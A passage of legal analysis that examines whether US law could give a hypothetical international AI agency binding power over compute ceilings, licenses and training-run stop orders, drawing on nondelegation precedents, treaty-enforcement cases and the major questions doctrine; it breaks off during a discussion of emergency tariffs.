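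The federal government sides with the Sixth Circuit. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority decides the case from a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own decision, so the Authority has in practice made a recommendation. The example is convincing for a fine that can wait, which may be all the government needs to defeat a challenge to the whole statute, but it is less convincing for a search, which the FTC cannot undo. FBT Gibbons also points out that suspensions are not automatically paused during an appeal, so a trainer may be out of work for much of the review.

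The Supreme Court may settle the question. After *Consumers' Research*, it sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits both reached the same conclusions as before. On August 28, 2026, Sauer and colleagues asked the Justices to hear the Fifth Circuit case, in which two petitions were then pending. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Authority still enforces its rules in most of the country.

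The disagreement matters for AI because the example agency would both make rules and enforce them. A new ceiling on computation resembles a racing rule, and an American official could review it before it took effect. An order to stop a training run resembles a suspension. If the order binds the developer at once and the official reviews it a month later, the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would probably allow the arrangement and the Fifth Circuit's probably would not.

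### Agencies that pass on their own power

In all these cases Congress had chosen the outsider, or at least told an agency to run a program in which the outsider could help. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit dealt with an agency that acted without permission from Congress. The Communications Act required established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors in some circumstances, and it told the FCC to decide which parts. For some parts, the FCC left much of the decision to state utility commissions, reasoning that market conditions varied by location.

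The D.C. Circuit set that arrangement aside. When Congress gives a power to an agency, courts usually presume that the agency's head may pass it to subordinates. The court held that the presumption is reversed for outsiders, so an agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress wanted it to share the decision with them. It reasoned that if an outsider makes the decision, voters cannot easily tell whom to blame, and the outsider may pursue goals that the agency does not share. The court treated the state commissions as outsiders even though they were public bodies.

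The court accepted that an agency may still collect facts from outsiders, take their advice, or, where reasonable, make its own approval conditional on theirs, as when a federal permit requires the applicant to have a local one too. If the Commerce Department had authority over large training runs, it could therefore ask an international agency how dangerous a planned run looked. It could not decide on its own to make the international agency's answer final. Congress could remove this obstacle by authorizing the arrangement, because *U.S. Telecom* is a rule about reading statutes, not a limit on what Congress may do.

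### Ku, Swaine and the Harvard note

Courts have never decided whether to treat international bodies like private companies, like state commissions or as a category of their own, but law professors have argued about it since at least 2000. Julian Ku is one of the main critics of international delegation, and his argument is mostly about control. The fullest reply is *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review that also sets out his position.

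The President does not appoint the staff of an international organization and cannot fire them. Congress pays only part of the budget (the US share of the United Nations budget was 22 percent in 2005), so it has less financial influence than it has over a federal agency. Responsibility is also shared so widely that voters may struggle to trace it. Ku infers that such organizations lack democratic legitimacy. He adds that the United States cannot give them its own legitimacy, because the delegation itself is constitutionally doubtful. He thinks courts should require an exceptionally clear statement from Congress before enforcing an international delegation.

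Ku's point about legitimacy comes close to assuming what he needs to prove. Constitutional doubt is supposed to prevent the United States from lending legitimacy to an international body, but that doubt disappears if the delegation is constitutional. His point about control does not have this problem, and it has become stronger since he made it. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* answers that courts had long accepted federal agencies whose heads the President could not freely remove, citing the 1935 precedent that protected the FTC. The Supreme Court overruled that line of precedent in its 2025–26 term, with an exception for the Federal Reserve, according to the law firm MoloLamken. Since the Court now insists on presidential control of the FTC, it may not accept an international agency in which the President controls one vote out of thirty.

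The Harvard note also argues from the text of Article I that a power to cap computation is no more legislative when foreign officials hold it than when American officials do, so the same test should apply to both. That is a fair reading of Article I alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the private nondelegation cases, which treat the recipient's identity as a separate question. To distinguish those cases, the note's defenders would have to show that an international body is a public authority of the right kind.

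The more original argument in *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* is that judges should step in only if they are better than Congress at telling good international delegations from bad ones. Even if giving power to international bodies is often unwise, that is a reason for Congress to refuse. Congress can see the risks in advance and can keep the powers narrow or stay out altogether. The note also warns that a special rule requiring clear drafting might weaken American negotiators, because other countries do not write treaties with US canons of interpretation in mind.

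John McGinnis, another critic, thinks Congress has little incentive to be careful because voters know little about international bodies. In a survey he cites with Ilya Somin, 58 percent of respondents knew that the Supreme Court rules on whether laws are constitutional, while 35 percent said they had heard of the International Criminal Court. The note replies that people may care less about some international issues. It reports more than 3,000 newspaper items on the criminal court and 57 on the domestic panels that used to set copyright royalties. These counts support the claim that coverage follows importance, but they do not show that voters watch foreign and domestic bodies of equal importance equally closely, as the note's argument requires.

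Edward Swaine, writing in 2004, agreed with the critics that giving power to an international institution differs from ordinary lawmaking, since no single country can easily control a body with many members, and international commitments tend to last. But he thought these features could serve a constitutional purpose. The Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states partly so that no government has too much, and an international body can also check federal power. Swaine still considered some kinds of international delegation problematic.

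Swaine's argument is a useful reminder that the Constitution is not meant to keep as much power as possible in federal hands, but it works less well for the example agency. American states check the federal government, but they answer to American voters and are bound by the Constitution. The agency would answer mostly to other governments. It would also centralize decisions that dozens of governments now make separately, so moving power over frontier AI out of Washington would leave that power more concentrated globally. Even a judge who found Swaine persuasive would need a rule for telling acceptable delegations from unacceptable ones, and a general preference for dispersed power does not supply one.

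### Private firm, state or agency?

Like a federal agency, the example agency would have expert staff, public duties and a mandate to prevent harm, and it would not seek a profit. It would differ in who controls it, because no American official could fire its director or rewrite its rules.

A US state is a closer match in one respect, because the federal government does not run it. Congress sometimes adopts whole bodies of state law. One federal statute applies a state's criminal law to many offenses on federal land within that state, and in 1958 the Supreme Court upheld the statute even though it incorporates changes the state makes later. A defender of automatic adoption would rely heavily on that decision. But the statute filled gaps in small federal areas with rules already in force in the surrounding state, whereas the example agency would write a single rule for a national industry.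 The Constitution also limits what a state may put in its laws, but it would not bind foreign governments when they voted on a ceiling.

Congress has more control over a private firm than over an international organization. It can regulate the firm, tax it, or order a federal agency to supervise it, all without the agreement of a treaty partner. Critics of international delegation reasonably emphasize this difference. If the Constitution requires supervision of a horseracing nonprofit in Kentucky, it would be odd if it required none for a more independent body with power over a much larger industry. The best reply is that *Carter Coal* was mainly about self-interest, so a disinterested public body needs less supervision. The strength of that reply depends on whether the body's members really are disinterested.

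Defenders of international delegation say that the United States can still keep control through its vote or its right to leave. An ordinary vote gives it little control. With one vote in thirty, the United States can argue and look for allies, but if it loses, the decision takes effect against its wishes.

A US veto is much better. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* treats a body in which the United States has a veto as leaving the final decision with the United States, and gives the pesticide exemptions at issue in *NRDC v. EPA* as an example. If the example agency gave the United States a veto, nobody could cut the ceiling to 10^25 operations without American consent. But a veto can only block decisions. It could not raise a ceiling that had come to look too low, or grant a license to a developer whose application the other members refused. The commission in *Adkins* had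 more power than a veto gives, because it could change a price as well as reject it.

The right to withdraw is a weaker defense against a nondelegation challenge than it seems. Congress can always end a delegation within the United States by repealing the statute that gives it effect, whatever the treaty says. But Congress could also have repealed the coal statute that the Court struck down in 1936. In private nondelegation cases, courts consider whether an official can overrule a particular decision, and leaving an organization is a drastic way to do that. Suppose the agency stops an American training run that the President thinks is harmless. The President could give notice of withdrawal, but the United States would lose the limits on everyone else's training runs in order to save one of its own, and the notice period might well outlast the dispute.

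The option to withdraw does give the United States influence. The Harvard note argues that an organization will be careful not to offend a member it badly wants to keep, and an AI agency would badly want to keep the country where much of the frontier training takes place. But this influence depends on the organization's fear that the United States will leave, and a court could not easily check whether it had worked in a particular developer's case.

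*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* admits a further difficulty in a footnote. Countries give power to international bodies partly to make promises that other countries will believe. The more easily the United States can overrule the agency, the safer the scheme is in court, but the less reason China or any other country has to believe its promises. According to the note, this is a matter of degree, and a country can keep some control and still make a credible promise. That seems right, but it does not specify how much control would be enough for a court.

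### The example agency, with and without American approval

Suppose that under the implementing statute, no decision of the example agency takes effect in US law until the Secretary of Commerce approves it. The agency votes to cut the ceiling from 10^27 to 10^25. The Secretary reviews the evidence, decides that 10^26 is low enough, and adopts that figure. The Secretary may also grant a license that the agency has refused, and the agency can stop a run only if the Secretary signs the order.

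This version would very probably survive a private nondelegation challenge, even if a court treated the agency as a private company, because the agency would advise, as the coal boards did in *Adkins*, and the Secretary would make the law. The court would then face only the ordinary question of whether Congress had given the Secretary an intelligible principle, and the careful statute does that.

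The Secretary must still be free to disagree with the agency on policy. A statute saying that the Secretary "shall approve" any decision consistent with the treaty would repeat the mistake in the original horseracing law. A deadline after which silence counts as approval is probably acceptable if the Secretary has a real chance to review the decision first. Emergency stop orders are harder, because a dangerous run might finish before the Secretary completed the review. If the statute made such orders binding at once and let the Secretary review them within a week, the outcome of a challenge might depend on which appeals court heard it, at least until the Supreme Court resolves the horseracing dispute. The United States would also break its promise to the other members whenever the Secretary chose a looser limit than the agency's, though this would be a diplomatic problem and not a constitutional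 one.

If the Secretary had no role, the agency could cut the ceiling to 10^25 over American objections, and under the statute the new figure would bind every developer in the United States the next day. A court that followed the Harvard note would ask only whether Congress had supplied a policy and boundaries. The careful statute does, so the scheme could pass. A court that followed the private nondelegation cases would ask whether any American official could have overruled the agency, and none could have.

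The Supreme Court has never had to choose between these approaches, so its choice is hard to predict, but the second version looks more likely to fail than to succeed. In its cases on outside recipients, the Court has repeatedly focused on whether a federal official has the final word. Its recent decision on the FTC suggests that it cares more about presidential control than it used to. Suing, the usual remedy for a badly run agency, might also be impossible, because many international organizations are immune from lawsuits in US courts. A judge could still check the agency's findings when the Justice Department asked for a penalty, and refuse to enforce a ceiling that had nothing to do with the harm Congress named. That would be some protection, though a developer would have to break the rule, or at least risk a lawsuit, to get it.

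The three powers are not equally vulnerable to challenge. A ceiling applies to all developers alike, so members cannot easily use it against one company, and Congress could limit the agency's choice to a stated range. Licensing lets members decide the fate of a particular American company, so the suspicion of self-interest that defeated the coal scheme is much stronger there. The power to stop a run is probably the most vulnerable, even though it was the easiest to defend when a federal agency held it. The main worry then was how much judgment officials would use, and tests of a partly trained model leave them relatively little. With an international agency, the worry is that foreign officials would be directly coercing an American company, which better tests would not change. The developer might also raise a separate constitutional objection, that anyone with such power must be a properly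 appointed federal officer.

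## How have US courts treated rules made by international bodies?

If the example agency cut its ceiling without American approval and the Justice Department asked a judge to enforce the new figure, the judge would find little precedent. The closest case is a 2006 decision about a pesticide, in which a federal appeals court warned that treating an international body's decisions as US law would raise serious constitutional questions, and interpreted the statute to avoid them. Courts have also dealt with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, drugs that a United Nations commission places under control, and fish caught in breach of foreign law. No court in these disputes struck down a statute for giving power to a foreign or international body, but none of the statutes was quite like the example agency's.

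### Methyl bromide and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Congress wrote its terms into the Clean Air Act in 1990. The Protocol covers methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and using it by 2005, except for amounts the parties later permitted for "critical uses". Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt critical uses, but only "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol.

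For 2005 the United States asked for an exemption of about ten thousand metric tons, covering sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked, then allowed 8,942 metric tons at an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. Of that, 7,659 could be new production, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. Under the parties' conditions, a country was to permit new production only if its stocks could not meet the need and it had taken every technically and economically feasible step to use less.

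EPA's rule allowed the full 8,942 tons, including all 7,659 of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, accused EPA of ignoring the conditions. EPA had not subtracted the existing stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the entire allowance. It had also let other users draw on those stocks and had not checked again whether farmers could manage with less. NRDC's expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. EPA answered that it had kept to the tonnages and that the rest of the parties' text was only encouragement, not a requirement.

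In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the conditions were law before it could decide whether EPA had met them. It ordered extra briefs on that question after oral argument. In an opinion by Judge Randolph, the court held that the conditions were not law, so EPA won even if it had broken them.

Congress had told EPA to act consistently with the Protocol, but Randolph did not think the parties' later decisions were part of the Protocol. Nothing in the treaty suggested that US courts would enforce them. The parties also weren't interpreting an unclear phrase, because the treaty gave no details of the exemption to interpret. Randolph called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree", which courts usually refuse to enforce even in ordinary contracts. He also noted that the parties met again to set the 2006 exemptions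 well after EPA's rule took effect, and they neither used the treaty's procedure for noncompliance nor told the United States to change course.

Randolph imagined a treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to conserve fossil fuel but do not specify how. Representatives of the three countries later agree to lower the speed limit on major highways to 45 miles an hour. "No one would say that United States law has thus been made," he wrote.

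The speed-limit example is less helpful than it looks because, as Cotter (2008) pointed out in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, the imaginary treaty does not mention speed limits, whereas the Montreal Protocol banned methyl bromide and left the exceptions to the parties. A closer analogy would be a treaty that set a limit of 45 miles per hour and let the parties agree on which roads could have higher limits. Many drivers would still be surprised that a meeting abroad had set their speed limit, but a judge could not dismiss the idea so quickly, especially if Congress had told the Transportation Department to follow the treaty.

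### The question that the D.C. Circuit avoided

Randolph reasoned that if the parties' decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking power to an international body or let the parties amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He cited Ku and Swaine as evidence that scholars disagreed about whether the Constitution permits such a delegation. In his view, treating the decisions as law would raise serious questions under the nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution's procedures for making law and the separation of powers.

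Randolph left those questions open, so *NRDC v. EPA* does not decide whether international delegation is constitutional. When a statute has two plausible meanings, courts usually prefer the one that avoids a serious constitutional doubt. Randolph found it "far more plausible" that Congress had accepted a continuing political commitment than that it had handed lawmaking to annual meetings.

A developer would still quote the warning, with some reason. The judges were troubled even though the facts were rather favorable to the treaty. The parties decided by consensus, so the United States had agreed to every condition. The example agency, by contrast, could lower its ceiling over American objections.

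Avoidance is less useful to either side, because it works only if the statute leaves room for a second reading. If Congress made it illegal to train a model above "the ceiling that the agency has in force", the statute would have no second reading, and the court would have to answer the question that Randolph left open.

Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to keep the ruling narrow. He thought it was enough that the Protocol did not make the decisions binding in US courts and that the decisions did not interpret any ambiguous words in the treaty. He did not rely on the constitutional doubts. He also rejected Randolph's comparison with a 1988 case, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce an International Court of Justice ruling against US funding of the Contras in Nicaragua. Congress had approved that funding in a later statute, which overrode the treaty, but it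 had not overridden the Montreal Protocol in this way. Edwards left open what should happen when the United States promises in a treaty to accept a tribunal's rulings and then loses.

Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, argued in *NRDC v. EPA*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, that the court had overlooked a third possibility, that the decisions could bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in US courts. He had never heard anyone suggest that they had no legal force at all. Hollis was also less worried than Randolph about the Constitution, because he thought a statute that Congress had already passed could give an international decision domestic force.

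His third possibility is the normal status of a treaty that is not self-executing, and ruling for EPA on that ground would have been less startling. John Knox, commenting on the post, explained why the court might have found that hard to do. Congress had required EPA's exemptions to be consistent with the Protocol. If the parties' decisions bound the United States under the Protocol, a US court would probably have had to enforce them through the statute, which would have raised the constitutional question again.

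### Adjustments

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also make "adjustments", which change its terms for all parties without formal amendment or ratification. The 1997 agreement to end the use of methyl bromide was one. Since 1990, the Clean Air Act has defined the "Montreal Protocol" to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". On its face, this definition adopts new adjustments automatically.

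NRDC and EPA agreed that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments, so the D.C. Circuit did not consider whether Congress may adopt adjustments in advance. Knox asked how the court would handle a claim that EPA had violated an adjustment. The court could hardly call an adjustment a political commitment when the treaty makes it binding, but on Randolph's reasoning an enforceable adjustment would raise the same constitutional problems. Such a lawsuit would be closer to a dispute over the example agency's ceiling than *NRDC v. EPA* was.

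For methyl bromide, Congress supplemented the definition with a further statute after the 1997 adjustment. It told EPA to phase out the pesticide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Members of Congress could read that schedule before they voted, and if the parties had tightened it in 1999, EPA could not have imposed the stricter version on American farmers. The equivalent for AI would be a statute that adopted the example agency's ceiling as it stood on a named date. That would raise almost no delegation problem, but it would defeat much of the purpose of having the agency, because each change would need a new vote in Congress.

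### A judgment from The Hague

The question Edwards left open reached the Supreme Court two years later. Ernesto Medellín was one of 51 Mexican nationals whom US authorities had not told of their right to consult Mexican consular officials. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that they were entitled to have their convictions reconsidered, even if state rules treated the issue as waived because they had not raised it at trial. Texas, which had convicted Medellín, refused to comply. President George W. Bush then ordered state courts to give effect to the ruling.

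In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled for Texas on both issues. The United States had agreed to let the international court resolve disputes about the consular treaty, and under the United Nations Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions in its own cases. The majority read that phrase as a promise by governments to act, which judges could not enforce by themselves. The Charter also lets the winning country go to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. The majority inferred that Congress and the President had kept the option of not complying, which they would lose if judgments took effect automatically in US courts. The Court also held that the President could not give the judgment domestic force on his own.

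The majority in *Medellín* would have expected the ratifying countries to have "clearly stated" any intention to give international judgments domestic effect. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, reads this as a rule about delegation. He was puzzled by both halves of the decision, because the Court had enforced many earlier treaties without such a statement, and in 2003 it had let a President override a California law that interfered with an agreement to settle Nazi-era insurance claims.

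McGinnis attributes the difference to who made the decision. Courts enforcing an ordinary treaty apply terms that the President and the Senate accepted, but enforcing the international court's judgment in *Medellín* would have let a foreign tribunal determine what US courts had to do. In the insurance case, the President was pursuing his own policy and could be held to account for it, whereas in *Medellín* he was carrying out a ruling whose merits he disputed, and he could blame it on the international court.

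On this reading, the Court left international delegation possible but made it harder to enact, because senators must vote for words that openly give the power away and opponents can object beforehand. McGinnis thinks this extra hurdle is justified, given familiar worries about public knowledge and control of international bodies. He also notes that all the justices seemed to assume that legislation could make such judgments binding domestically. That assumption is encouraging for the example agency, but the question was not before the Court.

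McGinnis's theory explains the result well, but the majority opinion only partly supports it. In the passage he relies on, the Court objected that "sensitive foreign policy decisions" would pass from the political branches to state and federal courts, which are American institutions. The majority also mentioned interference with state criminal procedure, a concern that an order to an AI company would not raise. A later court could therefore treat *Medellín* as a rule about treaties in general, or about protecting the states. A careful drafter would still include the clear statement.

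McGinnis also argues for a stricter limit on Congress. He accepts that Congress can let the President act once some event occurs, such as interest rates rising above a certain level, but he thinks it cannot make the President's power depend on the approval of people the President does not control, such as the heads of certain banks. President Bush had taken a similar position in 2003 on a diamond trade statute that was to take effect only once he certified that the World Trade Organization or the Security Council had given its approval. Bush thought that making the statute depend on either body's approval would unconstitutionally delegate legislative power, so he treated the certification as a matter for his own discretion.

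That position is hard to reconcile with *Currin v. Wallace*. In that 1939 decision, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture impose standards on a tobacco market only if two thirds of its growers approved. If tobacco growers may block a federal rule, an international agency probably may too. Congress could then let the Secretary of Commerce set the ceiling on training runs but require the example agency's consent before the Secretary raised it, which would give the agency power to block an American rule but not to write one.

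*Medellín* and *NRDC v. EPA* together create a dilemma for the drafters of an AI statute. If the statute is vague about whether the agency's decisions bind anyone other than governments, a court would conclude under *Medellín* that they do not. Clear language would prevent that reading, but it would also remove the ambiguity that let the D.C. Circuit avoid the constitutional question in *NRDC v. EPA*.

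### Drugs that the United Nations lists

Congress and the Senate have sometimes clearly given foreign decisions domestic effect. McGinnis gives two examples. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), panels of members from two countries made binding decisions on whether American companies could obtain extra duties on underpriced Mexican and Canadian imports. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors may search private property in the United States. The panel decisions resemble direct orders, while the inspections are fact-finding. A provision of the Controlled Substances Act, 21 U.S.C. 811(d)(1), is closer to the example agency's ceiling because it gives effect to general rules that an international body can change by vote.

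The United States belongs to the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that lists drugs its members must control. The World Health Organization recommends additions, which the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs accepts or rejects by a simple majority of the members voting. A new listing binds each country when it receives notice, so the United States can be bound by a listing it voted against. A country may ask the Economic and Social Council, another United Nations body, to review the decision.

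If a treaty in force on October 27, 1970 requires control of a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" placing it in whichever of the five federal schedules he considers most appropriate for meeting the obligation. He does not have to make the usual findings about the drug's dangers and medical value, or follow the usual procedures. The lists of drugs under those treaties have continued to change since 1970. In 2015, for example, the United Nations added an opioid called AH-7921. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) responded by placing it in schedule I, the strictest category, without inviting public comment, and unauthorized possession became a federal crime.

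Critics argued in 2023 that the provision lets the United Nations write American criminal law, even though voters cannot remove the officials involved and the DEA cannot overrule them. The critics rely mainly on the private nondelegation cases, and the phrase "shall issue an order" supports their argument. The original horseracing law had a similar defect.

But the Attorney General has more freedom than the Federal Trade Commission had under that law, because he chooses the schedule. For example, in an April 2026 order attached to Smart Approaches to Marijuana's *Petition for Review* (2026), acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used section 811(d)(1) to move state-licensed medical marijuana, and marijuana products that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, from schedule I to schedule III. The treaty's lists had not recently changed, but Blanche reasoned that several federal schedules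 would satisfy the treaty and that he could choose among them.

The D.C. Circuit had already limited the treaty's influence in 1977, when it held that the DEA must still seek a medical and scientific evaluation from the health department if more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty. Normal American procedure therefore applies, at least in part, where the treaty leaves a choice. The critics are still right about the more basic decision, because once the United Nations lists a drug, the Attorney General must control it and may decide only how strictly.

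Courts do not appear to have ruled on a delegation challenge to section 811(d)(1). They have upheld the Attorney General's ordinary power to schedule drugs and a faster temporary power, in decisions the Fifth Circuit cited in *Laird v. DEA* (2003). The judges in those earlier cases asked whether Congress had given an American official enough guidance, so the rulings do little to settle whether a United Nations commission may make the first decision.

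Blanche's order gave opponents of marijuana a chance to raise a nondelegation objection, but they seem not to have done so. New Directions Addiction Recovery Services' *Petitioners' Statement of Issues to Be Raised* (2026) lists thirteen objections. One, based on the major questions doctrine, is that Congress did not clearly authorize the Attorney General to use a treaty provision for such an important change. None is based on the nondelegation doctrine. The three issues that Smart Approaches to Marijuana listed in a related case are also about the statute and the rulemaking procedure. The choice makes sense, since these groups want stricter control and have no reason to attack the treaty that requires control.

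The D.C. Circuit declined on September 9 to block the order while the cases proceed, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge* (2026). In late November the opponents filed a brief calling the order an "audacious agency overreach", according to Angell's *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal* (2026).

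The outcome could still affect the delegation argument. New Directions wants the court to hold that section 811(d)(1) has a limited purpose and does not let the Attorney General choose schedule III when the treaty does not require it. If the court agrees, the Attorney General will have less discretion under the provision, and using it will look more like carrying out someone else's decision. A future defendant charged over a newly listed drug would then have a stronger delegation argument.

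### Fish, lobsters and foreign law

The Lacey Act prohibits trade in wildlife taken in breach of foreign law. It applies to foreign laws as they stand at the time, and Congress does not review each change. Defendants have repeatedly argued that this gives legislative power to foreign governments, but federal appeals courts have rejected the argument in the leading cases.

In *U.S. v. Rioseco* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit called a delegation challenge to the Lacey Act "neither original nor meritorious". A federal court had convicted Sixto Rioseco on two counts under the Act after he fished in the Cay Sal Bank area of the Bahamas, where he needed a Bahamian license. The Eleventh Circuit noted that the Eighth Circuit had rejected a similar challenge, concerning territorial law, in 1910. The Third Circuit had gone further in 1979, calling such objections "patently frivolous".

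The judges thought Congress had made the important decision itself. According to ELR's summary, *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), the Act merely keeps unlawfully taken wildlife out of foreign commerce. Bahamian law determines whether a particular fish was taken unlawfully, but the consequence in the United States comes from Congress.

In *United States v. Molt* (1979), the Third Circuit held that the Lacey Act covers only foreign laws meant to protect wildlife. A trader who breaks a foreign law by transporting a legally caught snake in a truck without registration plates therefore does not violate the Act. Within that limit, courts have read the Act broadly. According to ELR's *United States v. Lee*, the Ninth Circuit held that the Act covers foreign regulations as well as statutes, and that a breach can lead to criminal punishment in the United States even if the foreign penalty is only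 civil. A group of lobster importers lost an appeal in which they argued that the Honduran laws underlying their convictions were invalid.

Some lawyers still think the Act is unconstitutional. A paper published by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, objects that Congress has let foreign officials make federal criminal law without even requiring that they be legislators. The objection has some force against obscure foreign regulations and an international agency's technical standards. But accepting it would require courts to abandon a consistent line of decisions.

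These cases accept foreign rules that Congress has never seen, but they are a weaker precedent for automatic adoption of the example agency's ceiling than they first appear. The Bahamas regulates fishing to protect its own waters, and would presumably do so without the Lacey Act, so Congress has borrowed a rule that a government made for its own territory. The example agency would write a rule for companies in California, and the rule would apply there only because Congress had given the agency that role.

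Congress could copy the Lacey Act more directly by banning the sale in the United States of any model that a developer trained abroad in violation of local law. Courts would very probably uphold the ban. It would discourage companies from evading another country's limits, including any that country adopted at the agency's request, but it would not restrict training runs in the United States.

### Refrigerants, and a ceiling that Congress sets

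Congress took a more cautious approach in 2020 to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed in 2016 to cut the use of these chemicals. In the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, Congress wrote into the statute a phase-down schedule that ends at 15 percent of past levels in 2036. It told EPA to run a market in the allowances that companies need to produce or import the chemicals. The limits broadly match the international ones, but they are US law because Congress enacted them.

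RMS of Georgia, which trades as Choice Refrigerants, therefore challenged the statute over the power it gave EPA, arguing that Congress had given the agency "exactly zero direction" on which companies should receive allowances. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in August 2025. Judge Florence Pan wrote for the majority that Congress had enacted a "detailed program" and had left EPA discretion over how to allocate the allowances. Bloomberg Law reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *RMS of Georgia v. EPA*, on June 22, 2026. That leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place but does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

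This is the safest model for an AI ceiling. Congress could enact a first limit of 10^27 operations that falls to 10^26 after two years and 10^25 after four, to match what other governments had agreed. A federal agency would then issue the licenses. But nobody can forecast AI as confidently as the demand for refrigerants. More efficient training could make the schedule out of date, and the example agency could only recommend that Congress change it.

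If the example agency could change the ceiling itself, the arrangement would most resemble the drug-scheduling provision, section 811(d)(1). In both cases an international body votes on a general rule, the United States may lose the vote, and conduct that was lawful becomes unlawful for people in the United States. Neither side can take reassurance from the comparison, because the provision has lasted for more than fifty years without a court ruling on the issue. The ceiling would also be harder to defend, because an American official would have no discretion over a fixed number, whereas the Attorney General can choose among drug schedules. In that respect the ceiling is more like a Montreal adjustment, which Congress adopted in advance and no court has yet had to consider.

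The example agency's licenses would instead resemble the critical-use exemptions, for which countries asked the parties to permit particular amounts of a substance that was otherwise banned. But American farmers applied to EPA, which combined their requests and later turned the parties' decision into a domestic rule. Unlike an AI developer seeking a license from the example agency, no farmer needed individual permission from the parties.

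A stop order most resembles the judgment in *Medellín*, because an international body would be deciding a particular case and expecting the United States to give effect to the result. The Supreme Court refused to enforce that judgment without clear authority, which an AI statute could supply. But the judgment in *Medellín* was directed at a government. The NAFTA panels are a better comparison for an international body that decides the rights of American companies directly, and McGinnis suspects that those panels were unconstitutional. They did at least apply US trade law. An agency would be doing something similar if it could stop a run only after finding a dangerous capability listed in the statute. If its members could stop a run whenever they thought it unwise, its defenders would have no comparable US law to cite.

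## Could the President do it under existing statutes?

A statute that put the example agency's decisions into US law would need majorities in both houses of Congress, which the President might not have. The President could instead sign an executive agreement, accept the agency's ceiling, and order American developers to obey it under statutes that Congress passed years ago for other purposes. A developer who sued could then argue that Congress never gave the President this power, which is simpler than arguing that Congress gave away too much power. Courts would assess that argument under the major questions doctrine.

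### A rule about power plants

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets EPA limit pollution from existing power plants to whatever the "best system of emission reduction" can achieve, and lets EPA decide which system is best. EPA had used this provision only a few times since 1970, each time choosing a measure that would make the plant itself run more cleanly, such as a device that catches acid mist.

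In 2015 EPA chose a very different kind of system for carbon dioxide. It decided that the best way to cut emissions was to shift the country's electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. It then set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them just by burning coal more efficiently. Owners would have to produce less electricity, invest in a cleaner source, or buy credits from someone who had cut emissions further. EPA thought this could reduce coal's share of US electricity from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

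According to the Supreme Court's opinion (reproduced in FindLaw, 2024), EPA's modeling projected that the rule would impose billions of dollars in compliance costs, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. Another federal office predicted that it would reduce GDP by at least a trillion dollars by 2040. None of this happened, because the Court suspended the rule in 2016 and EPA repealed it in 2019.

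Moving production from coal to wind is, in ordinary English, a system that reduces emissions. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six Justices, accepted that agencies in earlier cases of this kind also had some basis in the text. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration had claimed that its authority over "drugs" and "devices" covered tobacco, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used a power to stop the spread of disease to halt evictions nationwide. The Court rejected both claims because it doubted that Congress would have granted so much power so indirectly.

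In extraordinary cases, therefore, an agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the statute (opinion reprinted in Barnett and Blackman 2022, *Constitutional Law*). EPA had only the word "system", which Roberts thought too vague.

Roberts relied on several signs that the case was extraordinary, but he did not rank them or explain how many a court needs. The rule would have had great economic and political significance. EPA had found a new power in a minor, gap-filling provision of an old statute. Congress had considered similar programs and declined to enact them. EPA had admitted that running the electricity grid was outside its traditional expertise.

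Congress can satisfy the major questions doctrine by being explicit, because the doctrine is only a rule for reading unclear statutes. If Congress had explicitly told EPA to move electricity production away from coal, West Virginia would have had no major questions argument. A developer challenging an explicit AI statute would have only constitutional objections, so the doctrine is mainly a problem for a President who acts without new legislation.

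### Tariffs under an emergency statute

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The Act lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency, and Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The tariffs started at 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. He later imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent.

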